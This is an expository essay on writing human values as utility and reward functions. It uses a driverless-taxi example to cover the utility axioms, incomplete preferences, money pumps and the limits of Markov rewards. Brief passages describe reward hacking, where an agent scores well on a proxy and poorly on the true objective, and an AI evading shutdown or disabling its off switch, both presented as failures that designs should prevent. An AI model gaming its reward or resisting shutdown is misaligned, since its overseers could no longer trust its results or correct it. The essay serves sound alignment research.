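# Writing human values as a mathematical objective: utility functions, reward functions and the cost of keeping them tractable

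## What it means to write human values as an objective

Engineers build many AI systems by optimisation. They choose a quantity, called the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system to increase it. The objective might be the share of test questions a program answers correctly, the points it earns in a game, or a prediction of how much people will like its replies. If the system's behaviour affects people, the objective has to include some account of what they care about. It usually has to be a single number, because the algorithm must determine whether each change is an improvement, and it can't do this if there are two separate scores and a change raises one but lowers the other.

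Most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, works in this format. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and judged that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which means making one such number as large as possible. They also found that 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79% never defined "values". The sample is tilted towards this result because the team drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of them about training on human preferences or feedback. The percentages therefore describe one research tradition rather than all thinking about alignment, though much of how companies train chatbots comes from that tradition.

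### Three outcomes for a taxi

A driverless taxi starting a booked trip can carry its rider safely to the destination, stay parked, or set off and crash halfway. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used these three outcomes to check objectives that researchers had written for self-driving cars. The rider wants a quick, cheap and smooth journey. The owner wants fares and low repair bills, and the neighbours, who may never ride in the car, want to cross the street unharmed. So time, cost, comfort and safety all affect how good a trip is. Knox and colleagues also list obeying the law, wear on the vehicle, pollution, and the interests of cyclists and regulators.

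The simplest record of what someone wants is a preference relation, which states whether the person ranks each option above, below or level with another. Nearly everyone would rank a taxi arriving above it staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. That ranking would be enough if the taxi could choose its outcome, but setting off is a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes that each have a probability. To judge whether setting off is better than staying parked, one also has to know how much worse crashing is than staying parked.

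A utility function supplies that information by giving each outcome a number, so that preferred lotteries have a higher expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Such a function exists only if the person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, called the utility axioms. Suppose staying parked gets 0, arriving gets 1 and crashing gets −99. A trip with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash is then as good as not driving, since 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. If crashing gets −9,999 instead, the break-even risk falls to one in ten thousand. Both functions rank the three outcomes identically, but when the risk of a crash is one in a thousand, driving is better than staying parked under the first function and worse under the second.

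Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the numbers mean nothing apart from the preferences they represent. Doubling all three utilities and then adding five to each would leave every choice between lotteries unchanged.

### From a trip to a formula

A drive involves thousands of small decisions, and a score for the whole trip is little help in making any one of them. The standard way to break the task up is to treat it as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (where the taxi is, how fast it is moving, what surrounds it), actions (steering, braking), and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state is assumed to contain everything relevant to what happens next, so how the taxi got there makes no further difference. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the taxi's action in each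 state, or the probability of each possible action.

A reward function R then gives a number to each step. The number for step t, written r_t, depends on the state the taxi was in, the action it took and the state that followed. If a trip τ passes through T states, it has T − 1 steps, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_{T-1}$$

The same policy will meet light traffic one day and a burst water main the next, so what the algorithm maximises is the expected return, an average over the trips that the policy might produce:

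$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

J is the objective. The return G acts as a utility function for whole trips, and each reward is the part of that utility assigned to one step. Other fields use different terms for much the same thing. Control engineers flip the sign and minimise a "cost", and researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution call it "fitness". Many versions also multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

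An example with invented figures shows how R affects which policy an algorithm chooses. Each minute on the road subtracts 1 point, arriving adds 100 and crashing subtracts 1,000. A safe 20-minute trip returns 80, staying parked returns 0, and a crash after ten minutes returns −1,010. A brisk policy makes the trip in 20 minutes and crashes once in 1,000 trips, so its expected return is 0.999 × 80 − 0.001 × 1,010, or about 78.9. A cautious policy takes 25 minutes and crashes once in 10,000 trips, for an expected return of about 74.9. An algorithm that maximises J will choose the brisk policy, even though it crashes ten times as often. If the engineer raises the crash penalty to 10,000, the expected returns become 69.9 and 74.0, and the same algorithm, still maximising J correctly, will choose the cautious policy.

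### The true objective and the proxy

An engineer chose those penalties, not the rider or the neighbours, so they may not match what those people value. To describe this difference, researchers assume a true objective, which is a function that scores outcomes as the people concerned value them. The function the algorithm optimises instead is called the proxy objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the two as r* and r̂, and treat a gap between them as normal because they consider human preferences too complex to codify exactly.

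Some of the gap comes from measurement. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start with the aims of a trip: little time, low cost, few collisions and little discomfort. Aims like comfort typically can't be measured directly, so they replace each aim with a measurable quantity. Duration in seconds and price in dollars closely match the original aims. For collisions, their example is peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), which is a much looser match, because a taxi that brakes hard to avoid hitting a child will score badly on it.

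The choice of what to learn from can also create a gap between the proxy and the true objective. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose true objective is to "drive safely and comfortably". Nobody knows how to write that down in full, and a natural proxy is to imitate human drivers. They compare two models. Model A predicts human driving a little better than model B on wide roads but worse near rare hazards. Because ordinary driving dominates the data, model A can get the better average score even though it is far more dangerous. Optimising hard against such a proxy may lead to reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as an agent performing well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one.

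Some tasks have no gap between the objective and what people want. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker decides whether the proof is valid, then a proof that passes the check is what people wanted. There is no such checker for taxis, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call mathematics exceptional in this respect.

Talk of a gap between a proxy and the true objective assumes that there is one true objective. This assumption is useful because without it there is nothing to measure a proxy's error against, but the taxi example already challenges it. The rider and the neighbours want different things, so someone must decide whose valuation counts as true. Even a single rider may have no settled view on how many minutes a smoother ride is worth. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe "preferential gaps", pairs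 of options where a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) adds that people often work out what they want during a task, in which case no finished objective exists at the start.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) takes the doubt furthest, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality often share no common measure. If Berlin was right, no utility function can represent human values completely, and Spizzirri calls the assumption that a utility function can do so "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". Spizzirri grants that a fixed objective is often adequate for a bounded, task-specific tool that people monitor from outside. A taxi on a mapped route comes closer to that description than a general-purpose assistant does.

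### Where objectives come from

Current AI training gets its proxies from three sources. Engineers write some by hand, such as the points for minutes and crashes above. They derive others from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model rates highly. Engineers also compute proxies by checking each output against a verifier or a rubric. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether the output meets a stated criterion, and a rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a language model usually marks.

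Marklund and colleagues point out that developers can mix these. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque and need human or other judgments, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

### Five meanings of "tractable"

Designers often defend a simplification by saying that it keeps the problem tractable. "Tractable" can mean at least five things, and an objective may be tractable in one sense but not in another.

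Writing a human value as an objective can mean claiming that a number can represent that value at all. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can assign a high number to each outcome, but it cannot record that she values one because of the other. If the vaccine stopped working, Miriam would presumably lose interest in it, but no one could predict that from the two numbers alone.

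"Tractable" can mean that a computer can find the best policy. A Markov decision process assumes that the taxi can see the whole state, but a real taxi cannot see behind a parked van and has to act on probabilities about what might be there. Murphy calls exact solutions to such partly hidden problems "wildly intractable", even for a designer who already has a correct model of the world, so designers use approximations.

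A third meaning concerns whether observations of people are enough to identify the objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that gives apples a higher utility than oranges could explain these purchases, but so could one that gives the highest utility to exactly that sequence of purchases. To exclude the second, implausible explanation, the analyst has to restrict the form of the function beforehand.

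Sometimes a tractable objective is just one that is cheap to measure. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of grading answers to medical tasks against rubrics. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $133.20 with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, which was cheaper partly because it used a lighter procedure. Across medical, legal and financial tasks, systems trained on Gemma's grades scored on average about one point out of 100 below those trained with the best of the graders used for training. Opus was too expensive to include among those graders, so the experiment doesn't show how systems trained on its grades would have scored.

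Finally, researchers may simplify an objective so that they can prove something about it. Shi and Knox make the reward a weighted sum of trip measurements and find the weights by asking a person to compare imagined trips. Each answer rules out the weights inconsistent with it. Because the reward is linear, the remaining weights always form a convex region, one without dents or holes, and existing theorems then limit how many questions it takes to reach a given precision. Shi and Knox have other reasons for choosing a linear form, including that people can interpret it, but they acknowledge that their method makes sense only in a linear setting. A linear reward assumes that riders trade comfort against safety at a constant rate, which the theorems do not establish.

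These meanings conflict with one another. A utility function defined over entire histories can depend on whether the taxi kept a promise to wait outside a station, but a reward for the latest step cannot unless the designer adds the promise to the state. Yet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this extra freedom makes the function harder to identify from behaviour, and often harder to compute or maximise. One could avoid choosing a form for the function by listing every comparison a person would make between possible futures, but the list would be enormous and would offer little guidance on choices not already in it.

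### The steps and their assumptions

Building an objective takes several steps, and designers usually make each one workable by assuming something about people or about the task. Few projects go through all of them, and many go back and forth, but the logical order is this:

| Step | Usual simplifying assumption |
|---|---|
| Represent one person's preferences by a utility function | The person can rank any two outcomes, and one number per outcome captures the ranking |
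| Spread the utility over time as rewards | The value of a whole course of events is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the latest step |
| Combine several values into one score | Fixed weights suffice, so enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another |
| Learn the objective from human choices | People mostly choose what they prefer, and their errors are random |
| Combine many people's preferences | One common scale fits everyone |
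| Score outputs with verifiers or rubrics | Meeting the listed criteria amounts to being good |
| Test the objective | The cases tried resemble the cases that will arise |
| Optimise the objective | A higher proxy score goes on meaning a better outcome, however high the score gets |

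## Representing one person's preferences with a utility function

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent a person's ranking of lotteries if and only if the ranking meets four conditions, the utility axioms. A designer who writes a utility function for a taxi rider therefore assumes that the rider's preferences meet all four, whether or not anyone has checked.

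### The theorem

Write A ≽ B if the person likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ~ B if she ranks them level. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms like this:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
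- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is level with B.

Independence is the hardest to grasp at first, and Bowling and colleagues explain it with two coins that have the same weighting. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer to flip the first coin, whatever weighting the coins share, because they differ only in the prize for heads.

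If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number so that

$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that A and B give to outcome x_i. The converse holds too: anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms. The theorem doesn't yet deliver rewards for single steps of a trip, which take a further axiom about time.

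### Finding the number for a parked taxi

The taxi example has three outcomes. Arriving is the best and crashing is the worst, so set u(arrive) = 1 and u(crash) = 0. That leaves staying parked, and one question to the rider settles it. She can stay parked for certain, or take a trip that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes. At what p does she stop caring which she gets? At that point the two options have the same expected utility, so

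$$u(\text{parked}) = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

If she is indifferent when the taxi crashes once in ten thousand trips, then u(parked) = 0.9999.

The proof of the theorem repeats this question for every outcome. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity guarantees that each outcome has an equivalent gamble between the worst and the best. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, so any lottery reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

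The choice of 1 for arriving and 0 for crashing was arbitrary. Multiplying the three utilities by 10,000 and subtracting 9,999 gives 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −9,999 for crashing, which is one of the two functions the taxi example began with. The preferences determine the utility function except that we can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant.

Getting the answer from a real rider is harder than doing the algebra, because she has to distinguish a probability of 0.9999 from one of 0.99999. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list misjudging very high and very low probabilities among the well-documented ways that people depart from expected utility.

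### Incomparable options

Completeness requires a person to rank every pair of options, even if only as a tie. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan object to this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), citing the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that "a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball" except in some respect, such as mass or length. Happiness and justice may also be comparable only in some respect, as may a walk on the beach and breakfast. On Chang's account, a comparison needs a person to supply the respect or purpose that matters. The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026), and in 1962 he developed a version of the theory without it.

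Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which are easy to mistake for indifference. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives a test for telling them apart. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and a dollar is then added to the egg. If she was indifferent, she will now prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two identical pots of ten dollars is indifferent, so adding a dollar to either pot makes her prefer it.

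A utility function can't represent a missing preference between two options by giving them equal utility. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Those two would then have equal utility, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

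The dollar test relies on indifference being transitive, which it may not be. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. If she is indifferent wherever she can't taste a difference, no utility function fits her preferences. The designer must either give each extra lump a value she can't taste or treat all three cups as equal. Someone who isn't swayed by the extra dollar could likewise have complete preferences that are not transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such tests do reveal incompleteness.

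Still, people's preferences do seem to have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments published in 2019 and 2023 that found incomplete preferences in people, and give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. Current training methods mostly hide such gaps, because they ask a person to pick the better of two answers and don't let her decline. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to the system learning from her. For example, she may pick one option today and the other next week, and the system will treat the reversal as an error.

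### Absolute priorities

Suppose the rider says she would never trade a life for convenience. She prefers arriving to staying parked, but she won't accept any risk of a fatal crash to get there. Then staying parked must score at least as high as every trip whose probability p of arriving safely is below 1, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it must score 1. But arriving also scores 1, and she prefers arriving to staying parked. No number works for staying parked, because her preferences violate the continuity axiom.

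A utility can also be a list of numbers, compared by the first entry, with the second used only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words. Benavoli and colleagues use such a lexicographic utility for an AI system that ought to switch off when told to. The first entry concerns the shutdown instruction and the second the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading shutdown. A single number could do this only if it gave the first concern infinitely more weight than the second.

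A rider who put the risk of death strictly first would never get into a taxi, since every trip carries some risk, and would consider convenience only between options with exactly the same risk. Most people do travel, whatever they say about lives and convenience, so assuming continuity probably causes little error in modelling everyday risks. Continuity fits badly with prohibitions on what an agent may deliberately do, such as driving at a pedestrian or disabling its own off switch, because an agent can obey those and still have many options left to rank by the second entry.

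### How risk is spread

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the version below, which uses the now customary dollar amounts, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
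| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A and D. Set the utility of nothing to 0 and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of one and five million dollars. Choosing A over B means u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. Choosing D over C means 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁, so no utility function can satisfy both inequalities.

In each pair, both options have the same outcome with 89% probability: a million dollars in A and B, and nothing in C and D. Independence requires the chooser to ignore this shared outcome, but people who pick A and D don't. An extra 1% chance of getting nothing matters more to them when the alternative is a certain million than when it raises the chance of getting nothing from 89% to 90%.

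The theorem allows for ordinary caution about money. Someone with $1,000 in savings may refuse to stake it on a 20% chance of $10,000, even though the gamble pays $2,000 on average, and a utility function that flattens as wealth grows can represent this preference. But no utility function over the same outcomes can represent a concern with the pattern of chances itself, and Abel and colleagues conclude that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives.

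Fairness can raise the same difficulty. A dispatcher has one free taxi and two stranded passengers, Ana and Ben, whose needs are equal. She is indifferent between sending it to Ana and sending it to Ben. Independence then requires her to be indifferent between tossing a coin and picking Ana, though she may well think the toss is fairer.

She can satisfy the axioms by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "Ana gets the taxi after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the taxi because I picked her" are different outcomes with different utilities. The Allais chooser can do the same by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. Gustafsson objects that if people may split outcomes without limit, the axioms are compatible with any choices. He proposes splitting two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. That rule is sensible, but it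 makes the axioms depend on a prior judgment about what is worth caring about. Splitting also makes more work for the designer, who has to recognise each additional outcome and put a number on it.

### Keeping several utility functions at once

A set of utility functions can represent a person with preferential gaps, even though a single function can't. For example, the rider might be certain to take a trip if its crash risk is below 1 in 100,000 and certain to refuse if the risk is above 1 in 1,000, but have no settled view in between. If arriving has utility 1 and crashing has utility 0, every value of u(parked) from 0.999 to 0.99999 fits these preferences. We can keep the functions for all these values and say that she prefers one option to another only if every function gives it the higher expected utility. If the functions rank two options differently, she has a preferential gap between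 them. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* derives a representation of this kind, in which the set of functions is generally uncountable.

The set of functions doesn't always determine what the taxi should do. For a trip with a risk of 1 in 5,000, some functions assign higher utility to going and others to staying, but the taxi must choose one.

An average over the functions depends on how each one is scaled, which neither the theorem nor the rider's preferences settle. With a crash at 0 and arriving at 1, the midpoint of the values for u(parked) is 0.999495, which puts the break-even risk at about 1 in 1,980, so the taxi goes. We can also write the same functions with staying parked at 0 and arriving at 1, so that the value of a crash ranges from −999 to −99,999. The midpoint is then −50,499, the break-even risk is 1 in 50,500, and the taxi stays parked. Judging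 each option by its worst score in the set has the same problem, since the taxi goes under the first scale and stays under the second.

The designer could instead have the taxi ask the rider. Benavoli and colleagues favour systems that track their uncertainty about a person's utilities and defer to her when it matters, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count making hard choices explicit as an advantage of such representations. The taxi can reasonably ask before a trip, but not in the half-second before a collision. A fixed default, such as staying parked when in doubt, is always available, but it would then decide every case the rider left open. So the set records what she thinks more faithfully, but the designer has to supply a further rule for acting on it.

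### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms can argue that people ought to obey them, whether or not they do, because anyone who doesn't is open to exploitation. Gustafsson opens his book with an example of such exploitation, called a money pump. In 1955, a new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The dean charges her $20 each time she swaps her contract for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start the cycle again.

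A professor who foresees the whole scheme could stop partway, so Gustafsson constructs a version that works on people with foresight. The dean announces that he will offer the associate post and then, if she declines it, the assistant post. Before he makes either offer, she may pay $20 to end the meeting and keep the full professorship. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would swap the full professorship for the assistant post at the last offer, and that she would therefore accept the associate post at the offer before. If she refuses to pay, then, she will end up as an associate professor. She prefers the full professorship minus $20, so she pays to keep the post she already had.

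The money-pump argument is a good one against cyclic preferences, but incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. In an example that Thornley takes from Chang, someone holds an egg and a dollar. Her preferences permit her to swap them for a wedding album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar poorer. But they don't require her to make either swap, so she can keep the album.

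Gustafsson replies with a longer scheme that does force a loss, assuming a principle of precaution. Under this principle, it is irrational to enter a situation where one might permissibly choose something worse than what one has now and could not get anything better. An agent with gaps in her preferences who follows the principle will pay a little at the start to avoid a path on which she might later pay more.

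Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows it can trade the egg and dollar for the album, but won't then accept the egg alone. Thornley argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what trades are coming, the policy never requires her to act against a preference. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns a similar idea into a formal rule for choosing among plans and proves that agents who use it avoid certain losses, including in a broad class of cases with uncertainty.

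Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still ahead should guide a choice, so an egg and a dollar already given up are a sunk cost. Thornley's policy takes them into account. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice because attending to them leaves people worse off, but that reason doesn't apply here, where ignoring them leads to the loss. Exploitation alone therefore doesn't establish completeness. This also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms, which assume completeness, and for continuity he claims only "almost" a money-pump argument.

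Petersen argues that an agent following such a policy need not end up acting as if its preferences were complete. In Petersen's example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water. Once it has set off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but at the start it could have gone either way. For agents that meet options they had not foreseen, Petersen also proves limits on how far their choices can fill the gaps in their preferences.

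Incompleteness also faces objections that don't involve exploitation. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the second box. The second box offers the same chances plus a dollar, so it seems the person must take it. Yet however the coin fell, the person has no preference between the boxes' actual contents. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends taking the dollar. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears go further, using two principles about when one lottery is better than another to argue that many kinds of incompleteness about value are impossible. Someone who believes in preferential gaps can reject this conclusion only by giving up a principle that many people find plausible.

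Even someone who accepts every axiom may also be unable to follow them in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a planner who prefers road networks in which a delivery round to every town costs less than some threshold. Her preference is clear, but working out whether a large network meets it can take too long to be practical. They report a 2022 result that for many utility functions, no tractable procedure yields choices that comply with the axioms. An agent with such a function has to approximate or adopt simpler preferences.

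### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if the rider's preferences passed every test, they would be a poor model of her values, because "preference" is what philosophers call a thin concept. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Values such as health, beauty and helpfulness are thick concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

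A utility function records what a person prefers but not why, and the reasons matter when circumstances change. Two riders both prefer the slower of two routes, one because she gets carsick on the fast road and the other because the slow one passes her mother's house. If a third route opens that is smooth but far from the mother's house, they will disagree about it.

The reasons could be made into inputs, so that utility depends on measured smoothness, helpfulness and so on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is an improvement but not enough, because many evaluative concepts aren't features that can be observed directly. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. They propose modelling human decisions in three stages: evaluate the options under each value separately, weigh the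 values against one another where possible, and then decide. The second stage may leave some options unranked. An AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) takes up their criticism that developers of widely deployed AI systems assume that matching people's preferences amounts to matching their values.

The best reply, I think a defender of utility theory would say, is that a utility function was never meant to explain anyone's reasons.

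A utility function is meant to guide a choice, and any reason that would change what the rider chooses will affect her ranking, provided the outcomes are described in enough detail. For example, the carsick rider and the dutiful daughter have different preferences over trips on the third route. The rider also doesn't need to keep an endless list of rankings in her head. Gustafsson compares completeness to a calculator, which uses a small procedure to produce whichever sum someone asks for instead of storing the sum of every pair of numbers.

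This reply works if the designer has a complete ranking of every possible trip, which no designer ever has. At best, a designer has several thousand comparisons, and can extrapolate from them better with some idea of the reasons behind them. The calculator comparison supports this point, because it treats the procedure as basic and the preferences as its output. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that within a single context people are usually willing to trade off their values well enough for a utility function to fit.

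None of this answers their other complaint, because expected utility theory constrains how preferences fit together, not which ones deserve to be satisfied. A rider who enjoys frightening cyclists can meet all four axioms, and her utility function will be as well defined as anyone else's. A designer who wants the taxi to refuse her needs grounds other than her preferences.

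## Turning a utility function into rewards over time

A utility function for taxi trips gives one number at the end of each trip, but a learning algorithm does better with a number after every step.

One way of supplying those numbers always works. Write h for the history so far and t for a transition, which is one step of experience: what the taxi observed and what it did. The reward for t is then the change it makes to the utility:

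$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole trip. Bowling and colleagues observe that this requires only the four utility axioms, but the reward depends on everything that has happened so far. If ten different transitions can occur at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, and each needs its own number. Designers therefore usually choose a Markov reward, r(t), which depends only on the latest step, although it can't represent some preferences.

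### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number. If the hypothesis holds, a designer who wants a machine to pursue some goal only has to find the right rewards.

Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences the hypothesis is true of. Let t·h be the history that begins with t and continues with h. Their Markov Reward Theorem concerns preferences over lotteries of histories. These preferences satisfy the four utility axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference, if and only if some utility function represents them, gives the empty history 0, and obeys

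$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every t and h, where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a history of three steps this works out as

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

This is a plain sum of rewards if γ is always 1, and the usual discounted return if γ is a constant below 1. With ten possible transitions, a designer now needs 20 numbers, ten rewards and ten discount factors, however long the history is. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

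The discount factor may differ from one transition to another. A designer could set it to 1 during a taxi trip and 0 at the end, so that each trip counts in full and isn't affected by the next. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

### What the fifth axiom requires

Temporal γ-indifference means that starting with t shrinks the difference between any two continuations, A and B, by a factor that depends only on t:

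$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Suppose t is a ten-minute wait, A is a scenic trip and B is a dull one. A rider can choose between two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads means waiting and then taking the scenic trip, and tails means taking the dull trip at once. The second bet swaps the two trips. Both bets give the same chance of each trip and of a wait, and differ only in which trip the wait delays. If γ(t) is 1, she has to be indifferent between them. If she would rather not delay the better trip, γ(t) must be below 1.

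The theorem's formula follows from the axiom. If B is the empty history, which has utility 0, the equation above becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) then gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

A promise is enough to break the axiom. When a rider gets out at a station, the taxi's app either confirms that the car will wait for her (call this transition p) or sends no message (n). The car can then wait (W) or leave to pick up another fare (L). After a promise, waiting is better than leaving by 5 points, and without one, leaving is better by 1 point. The axiom would then require

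$$\gamma(p)\,[u(W)-u(L)] = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma(n)\,[u(W)-u(L)] = -1$$

Since discount factors are never negative, the first equation makes u(W) larger than u(L), and the second makes u(W) smaller. A Markov reward can penalise driving away from the station, but the penalty has to be the same whether or not anyone promised to wait.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend a closely related axiom, memorylessness, which lets us ignore the past when comparing futures. They find it reasonable that a state containing everything needed to predict the future should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But predicting futures and comparing them can require different information. The message about waiting may not affect how the car or the traffic moves, so a state built for prediction can leave it out, but the message determines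 whether the taxi may leave. Gratitude, taking turns and making amends also depend on the past.

Their paper also gives stronger axioms that lead to simpler rewards. Under memorylessness alone, a transition can multiply the value of everything after it. For example, an injury on the first day of a holiday might halve the pleasure of every later day. A plain sum of rewards requires a further axiom, additivity, which rules out such multipliers. Under the strictest axiom they consider, only the start and end states matter. They think this suits chess, where only the result counts, but not diving or figure skating, where judges score how the athlete performs.

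In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues conclude from the theorem that anyone who writes a Markov reward for a goal forces that goal to satisfy all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

### A goal with no Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves, without using the axioms, that some simple goals have no Markov reward. Its example is an environment with two states and two actions, where the goal is to take a different action in each state. In the version here, the goal is to take the same action in both.

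A delivery robot goes back and forth between two rooms on a fixed timetable. In each room it passes people on the left or on the right. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side in both rooms. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing on the left and right in room 1, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in room 2. Let d₁ and d₂ be the total discounted weights of the steps it spends in rooms 1 and 2. The side it chooses doesn't affect where it goes next, so these weights are the same for every policy.

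| Side used in room 1 | Side used in room 2 | Acceptable? | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | d₁L₁ + d₂L₂ |
| Right | Right | Yes | d₁R₁ + d₂R₂ |
| Left | Right | No | d₁L₁ + d₂R₂ |
| Right | Left | No | d₁R₁ + d₂L₂ |

The two acceptable policies have a combined value of d₁L₁ + d₂L₂ + d₁R₁ + d₂R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their combined value would also be higher. The totals are always equal, so no choice of the four rewards expresses the owner's goal. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well.

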